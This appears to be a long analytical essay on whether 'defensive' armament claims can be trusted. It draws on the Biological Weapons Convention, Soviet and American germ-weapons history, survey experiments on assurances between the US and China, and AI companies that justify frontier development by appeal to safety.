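According to *Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, the treaty opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force on 26 March 1975. Article I forbids states to make or keep biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It also forbids weapons and equipment designed to use them "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict". The same agent in the same quantity can therefore be legal or illegal depending on why it is kept, and the treaty does not define defensive research.

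The Biological Weapons Convention also does not settle who decides which equipment it bans. Switzerland reserved the right to judge this for itself, and the United States objected that no state should take such decisions alone. Under the American test, the ban covered an item if its design showed that it could serve only the banned use, or that its makers intended it to be capable of that use. *The Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the International Committee of the Red Cross, comments that few items would meet these criteria.

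Outsiders also can't measure a country's biological research by counting sites as they would count warships. In 2001 Donald Mahley, the American negotiator, said that the United States alone had thousands of sites relevant to the treaty, if not tens of thousands, and that their number and locations kept changing. His statement, printed in International Information Programs' *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"* (2001), contrasted these sites with the limited number of recognisable plants that make the main ingredients of chemical weapons. Almost any sizeable biological laboratory could switch to weapons work, so even a complete list of laboratories would not show whether a country intended to use them for that purpose.

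Britain's original draft of the treaty banned research on biological weapons and provided for on-site checks. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, notes that the American and Soviet negotiators took out both provisions.

### The Soviet programme

President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive programme in November 1969. The United States then destroyed its stocks, with reporters watching, and began converting its weapons laboratories to other research. At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the treaty, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its own programme. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly of the 2012 history he wrote with Raymond Zilinskas, puts the staff at 65,000. At least seven or eight plants were to start mass production only when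 a major war seemed near, so an inspector who counted finished weapons would have missed the plants' capacity to make them.

Two historians interviewed about a dozen Soviet weapons scientists, and Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, reports that all those who had worked in the secret laboratories had been told in KGB briefings that the United States had never stopped its biological weapons work. The usual story was that it had closed its military laboratories and moved the work to universities and private companies. Visits to the old laboratories could not disprove this. The Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured some of them in August 1972 and complained that the visit was superficial.

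From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Moscow false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to tell Moscow that a secret offensive programme continued, although the United States really had disarmed. The White House and the CIA learned of the operation only in early 1971, and it stopped by the middle of that year.

It is hard to say how much the deception mattered, and Leitenberg and Zilinskas have not always described its effect the same way. Their book calls it "a horrendous mistake", according to Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes them as writing that it "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax. Two years later Leitenberg told Congress that, having interviewed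 Soviet officials and scientists, he did not think the deception had affected the decision to violate the treaty. Both judgments could be right, because the deception could have enlarged the anthrax work without affecting that decision. Leitenberg also points out that the Central Committee papers he obtained never mention the deception, but they date from 1986 to 1992, so this is weak evidence about a decision taken in 1971.

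Zilinskas gives six reasons for the expansion, and most of them have little to do with what the Americans were doing:

- The Soviet Union had run a germ-weapons programme since 1928, so the institutions already existed.
- Its civilian biotechnology industry could provide cover.
- Leading biologists wanted money for genetics and knew that the military had it.
- The armed forces tried to acquire almost any new Western technology.
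- The General Staff thought the new weapons could help in a war with the United States or China.
- The programme had a good chance of staying secret.

The biologists' main spokesman was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo. He supposedly said that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Former weapons scientists largely agreed that he was the most influential person behind the programme. He could argue that the Americans were likely to turn the new genetics into weapons, and Soviet generals had no easy way to check this claim.

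So belief in an American programme probably made the expansion easier to approve and to justify to the staff, though Zilinskas thinks senior intelligence chiefs must have known the belief was false. A secret decree of August 1967 is more likely to have been a real reaction. It reviewed evidence of a large American programme, which did exist at the time, and called for matching Soviet preparations. But historians know the decree only from indirect evidence, and the Soviet programme stagnated so much in the late 1960s that the military reportedly considered closing it.

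The West learned how big the Soviet programme was only after the director of a Soviet laboratory defected to Britain in October 1989. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times to shut it down. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, although Politburo papers show that he knew. He had been honest when he announced the withdrawal of tank divisions from Eastern Europe, which NATO could watch, but that did not mean he would be honest about biological weapons.

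Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted the programme in 1992 and promised the Americans and British access to the military sites. Talks on access ended in 1996 without result, and three Defence Ministry laboratories remained closed to outsiders. Under Vladimir Putin, Russia went back to saying that the Soviet work had been purely defensive.

### The projects disclosed in 2001

On 4 September 2001 the New York Times article *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001) disclosed that the United States had been doing secret research of its own and described three projects.

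| Project | What it involved | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Clear Vision (CIA, begun in 1997) | Building and testing a partial model of a Soviet germ bomb, with no fuse and only harmless substitutes for germs | The CIA feared that the bomb was on sale abroad and had failed to obtain one |
| Bacchus (Pentagon) | Assembling a small germ factory in Nevada from commercial parts, also run with harmless substitutes | To show how easily terrorists could do the same, and whether outsiders could detect such a plant |
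| Jefferson (Defense Intelligence Agency) | Planning to recreate a modified anthrax strain that Russian scientists had reported making | To test the American vaccine, after Russia promised a sample and did not send it |

The White House called the work "purely defensive", and government lawyers had concluded that the treaty allowed it. But Article I exempts protective purposes only from its ban on germs, not from its ban on weapons. A State Department official argued that the treaty therefore ruled out even a partial bomb, whatever the reason for building it. The CIA's lawyers replied that the intent was defensive. Brugger's *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* reports that Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, a former general counsel of the US arms control agency, called the government's reading a "gross misrepresentation". The government's lawyers were settling the question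 in secret, although the United States had once told Switzerland that no state should settle such questions alone.

*Controversial US Biological Warfare Research* (Disarmament Diplomacy, 2001) quotes Alexander Gorbovsky, an official at Russia's munitions agency, as saying that countries could develop vaccines but that making a new strain of anthrax would break the ban on biological weapons. His objection had some merit, but Russian scientists had made the strain first and had called their work peaceful.

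James Leonard, who led the American delegation that negotiated the treaty, judged the projects "foolish, but not illegal". He thought such experiments could be justified if scientists and the public could examine them. According to the encyclopedia article *Project Clear Vision*, the United States had not listed Clear Vision in the declarations that treaty members exchange each year.

The White House did not know the full extent of the research. The Pentagon never told it about the Nevada factory, and nobody briefed President Clinton on the programmes. An American diplomat who sincerely assured Moscow that all such work was defensive would have done so without knowing about some of the projects.

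Foreign governments said little in public. A European official told Brugger that the disclosures would make it much easier for other countries to describe questionable work as biodefence. The attacks of 11 September came a week after the newspaper report, and allies became less willing to criticise American defence research.

### The rejected protocol

Since 1995 the treaty's members had been negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected violations. Mahley rejected it on 25 July 2001, six weeks before the newspaper report.

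He argued that visits would find nothing useful, because states would declare only some of the relevant sites and inspectors would regularly visit only some of those. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a country has 10,000 relevant sites, declares 500 and receives visits at 50. Inspectors would see one site in 200, and a cheating state would do its weapons work at one of the 9,500 undeclared sites. If a defensive state had a 99% chance of a clean report and an aggressive state had a 95% chance, a clean report would raise a rival's confidence in the state's good intentions from 50% to 51%.

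Supporters of the protocol had a more modest aim than this arithmetic implies. They wanted a government considering cheating to be unsure whether it could hide the work. Investigators could have gone to undeclared sites that looked suspicious, though nobody knows whether this would have deterred anyone.

Mahley also objected that inspections might expose American companies' secrets and harm biodefence, since a list of defensive projects would show an enemy where the United States felt weakest. Officials told Miller and colleagues that the need to keep the secret projects hidden was a significant reason for rejecting the draft. It would probably have opened to inspection the Ohio laboratory chosen to make the anthrax strain. Victoria Clarke, the Pentagon's spokeswoman, said that secrecy had "absolutely not" played a part, but she came close to conceding that it had when she added that the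 protocol would "make it very hard to do biodefense".

The fear was reasonable, because Soviet engineers had apparently copied one of their germ weapons from an American design described in declassified documents. The trade-off between transparency and security is worse in biology than it was with battleships, because the sensitive details are the ones an inspector would need to see to judge the purpose of the research.

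Few other governments shared the American view. In *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference*, Pearson, Dando and Sims count more than 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating states as willing to work from the chairman's text. *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, by Whitehair and Brugger, reports that the United States was the only country at the talks that did not support the protocol. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, said the Clinton administration would probably have rejected it too, but Elisa Harris, who had coordinated Clinton's policy on biological weapons, said that administration would have "embraced" it. The talks might have failed even without the American rejection, because some delegations wanted Western export controls on biotechnology abolished in return for their agreement.

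### Biodefence grows, and Russia accuses

In the weeks after 11 September 2001, someone posted anthrax spores to American politicians and news organisations, killing five people. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a critic of the response, estimates that the biodefence programme that followed cost $50 billion to $60 billion and that more than 1,000 high-security laboratories work on pathogens. In 2010 the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. A panel of scientists later found the laboratory evidence inconclusive, but if the FBI was right, the attacks used to justify the expansion came from inside a defensive programme.

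The United States also funded laboratories abroad, including several dozen health and veterinary sites in Ukraine, under a programme to secure dangerous germs left over from Soviet times. In March 2022, soon after invading Ukraine, Russia accused the United States of developing biological weapons there. The UN's head of disarmament told the Security Council that she knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine, and that the UN had neither the mandate nor the capacity to investigate.

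Russia followed the treaty's procedures, calling a consultative meeting of the members in September 2022, which ended without agreement, and asking the Security Council in November to set up an inquiry. Only China voted with Russia, while the United States, Britain and France voted against and the other ten members abstained. The vote shows that Russia's evidence had persuaded almost nobody on the Council, though abstaining did not mean that a member had found the accusation false. Russia's record did not help its credibility. Leitenberg calls every accusation of germ warfare that Moscow had made against the United States since 1949 a fabrication.

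The accusations have continued. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, deputy head of Russia's Security Council, accused the United States and NATO of running more than 300 secretive laboratories worldwide, without offering documented proof. The treaty, which had 189 members, still had no binding verification system.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group in 2022 to propose ways of strengthening the treaty, including verification, and had hoped for results by the end of 2025. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the treaty, with an AI-based verification system. Such a system might help to find unusual activity, but it would still have to distinguish protective purposes from hostile ones. *UNIDIR advances dialogue on science and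 technology for the Biological Weapons Convention* (Lopez Conte, 2026) describes discussions that the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, held during 2026 on what science could contribute. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) calls for new measures to cover threats to agriculture and equipment as well as risks from AI, which would further lengthen the list of relevant sites. The next review conference is due in 2027.

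### Looking for a counter-build

The best-documented reaction in this case came from the United States. Russian scientists published an experiment with an anthrax strain and called it peaceful. The Pentagon could not get a sample, so it planned to produce the strain itself. Clear Vision began in much the same way, after the CIA could not buy a Soviet weapon. Both projects were small, and in September 2001 the Pentagon said it had not yet produced the anthrax strain. But they show one side's research leading the other to copy it, even though both sides described their work as harmless.

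The much larger American expansion of biodefence research after 2001 is a poor example of a counter-build, because it was probably a response to the anthrax letters more than to anything a rival state had built.

Nobody has shown that American biodefence led Russia to build biological weapons. In a 2012 article, Putin wrote that future weapons would be based on new principles, including "genetic" ones, and his defence minister promised to carry out the article's programme. Some Russian commentators defended this by saying that the United States was already developing such weapons, but a government that wanted them for its own reasons would give the same excuse. Zilinskas takes the article as a serious warning, though it is not evidence that such a weapon exists.

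The lack of evidence is not very reassuring either. Leitenberg and Zilinskas describe Western intelligence in the 1970s on the Soviet programme, the largest of its kind in history, as "meager and often of dubious value". A smaller programme in the closed Russian laboratories could easily escape notice, whether or not American research had provoked it.

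## Survey experiments on defensive claims in the United States and China

In 1909 the British heard German assurances while counting German warships and already suspecting Germany's motives, so nobody can say how much the assurances alone mattered. A survey experiment can separate such influences. Researchers write a short scenario, vary one detail at random between respondents, and compare the answers. If the groups are large enough, a clear difference between them can be attributed to that detail.

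Political scientists have run several survey experiments on defensive claims in the United States and China. Most sampled ordinary citizens, who do not decide what their countries build.

### Seeing the rival's point of view

Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024), in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, ran parallel experiments in China and the United States to test whether ordinary people overlook how their own side's actions look to others. They found evidence of this in both countries, and the tendency was stronger among Chinese respondents. People who think this way will tend to believe their own government's defensive claims and doubt the same claims from a rival.

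Many scholars of international relations have recommended asking people to imagine the rival's point of view as a remedy. Kertzer and his co-authors also tested this. Taking the other side's perspective changed which policies respondents wanted, but it often made them favour escalation over cooperation. Summarising the work on his page in HKU's *Faculty members* directory, Quek adds that the exercise can backfire when people see a threat to their identity or goals.

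An American who considers Taiwan from Beijing's point of view may conclude that China's military moves come from fear, and worry less about them. But the same American may also conclude that China wants the island badly enough to fight for it, and support building more ships. Seeing the other side's view helps if the dispute is a misunderstanding, but it may only make the conflict clearer if the two sides want incompatible things.

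*Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, reaches a different result using existing data on the United States and China. It finds that perspective-taking reduced people's preference for escalation, although little of this effect came from a change in how they perceived the security dilemma. Both results could hold if perspective-taking calms some people and alarms others. Kertzer and his co-authors claim only that it can often backfire, and their paper deserves more weight because it was peer-reviewed. Abbe (2026), who reviews behavioural research on the two countries for American policymakers, also warns of risks in perspective-taking.

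Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, tried four other remedies. They surveyed both publics in early 2020 and again in mid-2023, and prompted respondents to think about something that theorists expect to reduce fear:

- the difference between offensive and defensive weapons
- the trade between the two countries
- the nuclear weapons on both sides
- the fact that each side's fear feeds the other's

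None of the prompts easily reduced the sense of threat. The first prompt corresponds to Jervis's idea of distinguishability, so the result is discouraging for any government that hopes to calm a rival's public by explaining that its weapons are defensive. It is weaker evidence against Jervis's argument, because he thought that seeing a state buy fixed guns and forts would reassure its rivals, and the survey respondents only read a prompt.

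Survey answers also have no consequences for respondents, even those who recommend escalation. Gries's *How Defensive Aggression Contributes to Great Power Conflict* instead used a two-person game with incentives, in which players could strike first to protect themselves. The players were 115 American, 106 Chinese and 99 Japanese students. Chinese and Japanese students struck first more often against each other and against Americans than against compatriots. The game measured fear but did not test whether a peaceful declaration would have reduced it.

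### Power and a record of restraint

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), tested what makes a rival's promise believable. In March 2018 they asked 1,028 Americans to imagine being policy advisers during a crisis in 2025. In the scenario, China demands that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. The Chinese leader says he looks forward to peaceful relations, but threatens to put pressure on American forces in the area if the United States refuses.

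The researchers randomly varied two details. Experts told some respondents that the United States was militarily superior in the region, and told the others that China was. Respondents also learned that China had settled a similar dispute with Vietnam in 2020. In one version China had kept to the deal since, and in the other it had recently pressed Vietnam for more concessions.

Cebul and colleagues measured belief in the assurance by asking whether China would still challenge American forces later if the United States gave up the islands. They also asked whether China would carry out its threat if the United States refused, and how firmly the United States should resist. The table gives the average change in each answer.

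| | Effect of a stronger China | Effect of a China that kept its deal with Vietnam |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in China's assurance (five-point scale) | −0.18 | +0.34 |
| Belief in China's threat (five-point scale) | +0.40 | Almost none |
| Willingness to resist the demand (four-point scale) | −0.18 | −0.29 |

A good record made the assurance modestly more believable without making the threat less believable. Average belief in the assurance rose from 1.72 to 2.06 on a scale from 0 to 4, and China's record explained only about 2% of the variation in people's answers. On a rough conversion of 25 percentage points per step, belief rose from about 43% to 52%, which is below the 80% that the rival in the earlier belief-updating example needed before it would stand down.

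Even this may overstate the effect of restraint, because the experiment compared a good record only with a bad one, not with having no record. In the bad-record scenario, China had also behaved more aggressively towards Vietnam, so respondents may have reacted more to the aggression than to the broken deal.

The finding about power bears more directly on build-ups. The Chinese leader gave the same assurance in every version, but respondents believed it less when China was stronger. Cebul and colleagues expected this, because a stronger state is more likely to win a war and so has more reason to make further demands later. A good record could raise credibility enough to make up for this penalty, but they found no sign that it removed the penalty itself. Respondents were still less willing to resist a stronger China, because its strength added more to the credibility of the threat than it took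 from the credibility of the assurance. This may suit a state that wants obedience, but it is a problem for one that wants others to accept its build-up as defensive, because the build-up itself makes its promises less believable.

In this scenario, though, China is demanding territory. Respondents might have trusted a state more if it had armed without asking for anything.

Power may also make the state that holds it feel more threatened. *The Damocles Delusion*, which draws on experiments in the United States and China as well as surveys and texts from political elites, finds that a sense of their own state's power makes people perceive more threats. It attributes this to a greater reliance on gut feeling. In separate work, Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer find that people favour the deterrence reading of a rival when they rely on intuition and tend towards diplomacy when they think carefully.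 Their evidence includes an experiment that put people under time pressure. If these findings carry over to governments, a build-up could make both sides harder to reassure, because the weaker side would discount the stronger side's promises and the stronger side would perceive more threats.

### When a build-up breaks a promise

In May 2024, 1,515 American adults took part in an online experiment about an imaginary military build-up set in the 2030s. Some read that China had announced a massive build-up, and others read the same about Japan. Half of each group also read that the build-up departed from the country's earlier commitment, which was a peaceful rise for China and military restraint after the Second World War for Japan. Respondents then rated how likely they would be to believe the country's future commitments, on a scale from 1 to 4.

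Learning about the broken promise lowered China's rating by 0.40 and the share of respondents who thought they would probably believe China by 18 percentage points. Japan's rating fell less, from 3.07 to 2.91, and the share who would probably believe it fell by 5 points, which could be chance. Everyone had read about a build-up of the same size, so the difference came from the promise, which makes this a cleaner test than the Vietnam scenario.

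A peaceful declaration may therefore be riskier than it looks, because a state that later arms will lose more trust than if it had never made the declaration, which theorists call tying one's hands. The declaration could be evidence of peaceful intent if an aggressor would fear that loss, but an aggressor that expects to win a war soon may not care whether foreigners believe its next promise.

The loss also depends on someone pointing out the contradiction, which American politicians and journalists often do with China but rarely with Japan, a US ally. Japan's loss was smaller, much as Britain was calm about the American battle fleet before 1914. Americans may have been excusing an ally, but Japan differs from China in many other ways, and other questions in the same survey did not show the pattern. Respondents also rated their support for the new policy, their willingness to work with the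 government, and their trust in the government and its citizens. Only three of these eight results, four for each country, showed a clear loss, and China's losses were no larger than Japan's.

A leader who breaks a promise might face punishment at home as well. In experiments published in 2017, Quek found that leaders who enter a conflict after promising not to fight lose public approval, partly for being inconsistent and partly because they miss out on the approval they would have gained by staying out. Levy and colleagues had found in 2015 that Americans disapproved of a president who broke such a promise, but a later replication did not find this penalty. All of these experiments concern going to war. A leader who promises restraint and then only builds weapons may gain popularity, as the British campaign for eight battleships suggests.

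### From respondents to governments

These experiments can show how a claim, a record or a shift in power changes belief when everything else stays the same. Historians of the German fleet or the Soviet germ laboratories can't isolate these effects, because they have only one version of events to study. But the experiments measure beliefs on a scale, and what a government builds depends on much besides its beliefs. In 1909 the British cabinet had reports on German preparations and had to raise taxes to pay for its ships, while survey respondents had only a few paragraphs to go on and no fleet to pay for.

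The scenarios are imaginary, but that matters less than one might expect. In a series of survey experiments, Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues found no evidence that making a situation hypothetical substantially changed the results. Adding contextual detail did make the effects smaller. Governments have far more detail than any survey gives, so one reassuring fact will probably affect a minister less than it affects a respondent.

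Ordinary citizens may also be better stand-ins for leaders than critics assume. Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental results, each pair testing the same thing on political elites and on the public, and concluded that political scientists exaggerate the gap between the two groups. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon found that members of Israel's parliament responded to costly signals of resolve much as the Israeli public did. But how credible a member found a signal depended more on their general outlook on foreign policy than on their military or political experience. The same act may therefore reassure one government but not its successor.

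Cebul and colleagues expected assurances to matter at least as much to leaders as to the public, because elites tend to be more patient and better at considering an opponent's perspective. They found similar results among the respondents who most resembled policymakers. The perspective-taking experiments are a reason for caution, since a leader who is good at imagining what a rival wants may not be reassured by it.

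Leaders also decide in groups. Wayne, Mukaigawara, Kertzer and Holmes (2025) ran a large experiment in which people judged an adversary's resolve alone or in groups. Groups started with higher estimates of resolve than individuals did and changed them less when given new information. Resolve means willingness to stand firm, which is different from aggressive intent. If groups judge intent in the same way, a cabinet will be harder to reassure than its members individually, and a costly signal sent after the first impression will achieve less than the formula predicts.

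The sender may not notice that its signal has failed. In three laboratory experiments published in 2016, Quek found that players with strong resolve were more likely to pay a cost to show it, but their opponents did not back down as the players expected. Those players were trying to look tough, but a state trying to look harmless could make the same mistake. It could give up something valuable, assume its rival has understood, and then treat the next ship the rival builds as proof of hostility.

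### Rival AI programmes

A limited search of research papers that excluded war games found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 testing how people judge a rival's AI programme. The closest work it found is *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States. Respondents gave their views on six military uses of AI that differed in how deadly they were and how much control humans kept. People who saw AI as beneficial were much more supportive of these uses. To the researchers' surprise, people who saw greater risks in AI were also more supportive.

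One possible reason is that people who think AI is dangerous want their own side to have it before a rival does. That would fit the logic of a counter-build, but the survey did not test this explanation, and another is that these people simply take AI more seriously in every respect. To test it, researchers would have to describe a rival's AI programme, randomly vary whether the rival calls it defensive and whether outsiders can verify that claim, and ask respondents whether their own country should build faster.

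## AI companies that build frontier systems for the sake of safety

Several of the companies that build the most capable AI systems say they are doing it to make AI safe. Their main rivals are each other. Many of their founders once worked together, so they know one another far better than British ministers knew Tirpitz, but this has not made them more trusting.

### Why a careful developer would build

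OpenAI opened in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Its founders announced that they wanted to advance AI for everyone's benefit, free from the need to earn a return. They thought the world would need a leading research institution willing to put a good outcome for all above its own interest. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), because advocacy alone would not be enough. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

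OpenAI also promised in the Charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Keeping this promise would be a costly signal, but making it committed OpenAI to little, because OpenAI kept the right to judge which projects were safety-conscious and how close they were.

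Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, gave a more technical argument in its *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). It argued that the most serious safety problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, so researchers can't study them in smaller ones. Some safety methods also work only with large models. For example, one method trains a model to criticise and revise its own answers according to written principles, which weak models do badly. Anthropic admitted that this research could speed up the technology it was worried about. It said that it had trained the first version of its model, Claude, in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. If so, Anthropic gave up the chance to launch a chatbot months before ChatGPT, but its rivals learned this only later, from Anthropic itself.

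Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a careful company can influence others to be more careful. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic. After a few such conversations, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". He concedes that it works best for the company in the lead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

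### A succession of new companies

DeepMind was the first of these companies, founded in London in 2010, when its founders had no comparable developer to distrust. One of them, Shane Legg, told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". But he and Demis Hassabis also wanted to solve intelligence as a scientific problem. In 2014 they sold the company to Google, after asking for an ethics board as part of the deal.

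Distrust of Google helped to start OpenAI. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". The email, which became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, is better evidence of his motives than the founders' later speeches because Altman wrote it in private, before the company existed. But he was also asking for support from Musk, who was known to fear Google's lead. The founders' other emails show more ordinary motives. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, wrote in 2016 that sharing research openly was useful for recruiting and that OpenAI should share less as AI came closer. By September 2017 the founders distrusted one another too. Sutskever and Greg Brockman reminded Musk of his fear that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis might create an AI dictatorship,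 and said they did not want a structure in which Musk could become a dictator himself.

Amodei's account of leaving OpenAI is similar. In *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), a Bloomberg interview, he cited distrust and dishonesty. He was speaking more than five years later, as the head of OpenAI's closest competitor. In 2024 he had put more weight on wanting to pursue his own vision instead of arguing with someone else's. Dubach reports in *Two Anthropics* that Anthropic raised $124 million in its first large funding round and that investors valued it at $380 billion by February 2026.

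Musk incorporated xAI in March 2023. Later that month he signed an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. He accused OpenAI of teaching its models to be politically correct, and said Google's co-founder Larry Page did not take AI safety seriously. He had also lost a struggle for control of OpenAI, so it is hard to tell how much he was motivated by fear of AI rather than ambition.

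In a memo to OpenAI's board, which also emerged in Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. In November 2023 he helped remove Altman, who returned a few days later. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and that June co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which promised to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. The founders did not mention OpenAI in their announcement, but they said they wanted to protect their work from short-term commercial pressure and would advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead.

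OpenAI is the clearest counter-build of the five, because Altman named the rival before he founded the company. The founders of Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence had mixed motives, including distrust, personal quarrels and the prospect of great wealth. Whatever the motives, each new company gave the existing ones another competitor.

### Would rivals have built anyway?

In his email, Altman gives the usual reason for building a technology one fears, which is that someone else will build it anyway. This is probably true of language models. Google researchers published the design behind them in 2017, and by 2021 Google had a capable chatbot that it kept from the public. But Google hurried to release one only after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. OpenAI may have changed when the race began, even if it could not have prevented the race.

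A philosophy teacher examines the argument in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. In a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by building whatever the other does, so neither can be trusted to stop. The post models two developers, each equally likely to win if both build. Winning is worth W, losing costs the same amount, and the winner loses control of its AI with probability q, which costs both sides D. If neither builds, both get zero. A developer whose rival has stopped gains from building only if

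(1 − q)W > qD, which means q < W ÷ (W + D)

If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, as in the table (W = 10, D = 90), the limit is 10%.

| A developer's expected payoff | q = 5% | q = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 |
| It builds alone | +5 | −10 |
| Both build | −4.5 | −18 |
| Its rival builds alone | −14 | −26 |

If the danger is 5%, the developer should build whatever its rival does. At 20%, it should build if its rival builds and stop if its rival stops. The two could then keep an agreement without punishing cheating, provided each was confident that the other would comply. Amodei and Musk have both put the danger at 10% or more, so by their own estimates they are roughly in this situation.

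How confident a developer needs to be that its rival will stop depends on the stakes. At 20%, it should stop if it is at least 44% sure, while at 12% it would need to be 81% sure. The post is a response to Hunter Ash, who objects that a side that falls behind in AI cannot retaliate. It correctly replies that the size of the loss from falling behind does not affect the 10% limit, but the size of that loss does affect how sure a developer needs to be. If the loss were 50 instead of 10, the 44% would rise to 71%.

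The model gives both developers the same chance of disaster, whereas a safety-minded company believes that it is more careful than its rivals. In an invented example, a careless company working alone has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. If a careful company with a 10% chance enters the race and is equally likely to win, the overall risk falls to 20%. But if competition makes both of them hurry, and their chances rise to 45% and 20%, the overall risk is 32.5%, which is higher than if the careful company had stayed out. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz makes this objection to Anthropic in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that by racing to build superintelligence in order to lead on safety, Anthropic encourages others to do both, and that its safety standards are too low to make this worthwhile.

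### Can outsiders tell safety from capability?

In *Comparing AI Safety-Capabilities Dilemmas to Jervis' Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the AI researcher Alex Ray applies Jervis's four situations to AI developers. Ray replaces offence with capability, the power to do strategically important things with AI, and defence with safety, which means that the systems stay under control and don't threaten a catastrophe.

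| | Investing in capability brings the advantage | Investing in safety brings the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders can't tell which a company is investing in** | Doubly dangerous. Ray thinks this is our world. | A dilemma remains, but companies may settle into a state without conflict. |
| **Outsiders can tell** | No security dilemma. A company that pursues capability gives others warning, so they can negotiate or respond. | Doubly stable. |

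Ray calls the comparison neat but not a valuable strategic insight. He finds it hard to imagine a convincing world in which safety itself brings the advantage, because a company can win recruits, partners and public support just by seeming safe. Amodei's story about recruits has this weakness because, as Mowshowitz points out, candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to say they admire its safety practices. AI companies also differ from Jervis's case in another way. A company that makes its own model safe is still exposed to everyone else's models, whereas a fortress protects its owner from a rival's army.

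Ray's doubts about telling the two apart are easier to support, because some of the best-known safety research also made AI more useful. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained an AI system by having people choose between pairs of its actions, a method they hoped would help align powerful systems with human wishes. OpenAI applied the method to language models and reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of one more than a hundred times larger. The method then helped make ChatGPT a commercial success. An outsider who saw OpenAI hire people for this work could not have told whether it was investing in safety or capability.

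Figures on safety spending might make a company's safety justification more credible, but outsiders can't easily check them. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of superintelligent AI. People familiar with the team told reporters in 2024 that it never received that much, and OpenAI disbanded the team that year.

### Promises on paper

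Rivals can check a company's conduct against its published safety policy. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic reasoned that if only careful developers paused, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

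This reasoning is sound in the model above, where a developer does worst when it stops and its rival continues. But a rival can't rely on the new policy to restrain Anthropic. It also can't easily tell whether the condition for a pause has been met, because companies keep their newest models private. The change makes Anthropic's next promise less believable, much as a broken commitment did in the survey experiment on China's build-up.

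The safety policy a company writes to comply with the law may differ from the one it takes seriously. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with California's AI safety law, SB 53, separate from its own safety policy. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin calls this framework weaker and objects that it has no binding rules on how Anthropic uses models internally. Calvin's list of grievances, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, also includes deals for $500 billion of computing power.

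Amodei answered Calvin by citing choices that he said had required sacrifices from Anthropic. The company had supported SB 53, delayed its Mythos model, clashed with the US Department of War and refused to sell to companies based in China. He admitted that critics could suggest an ulterior motive for each. Mowshowitz accepts that the sacrifices were real but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of the choices, which would make those choices weak evidence of its intentions.

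### The charge of regulatory advantage

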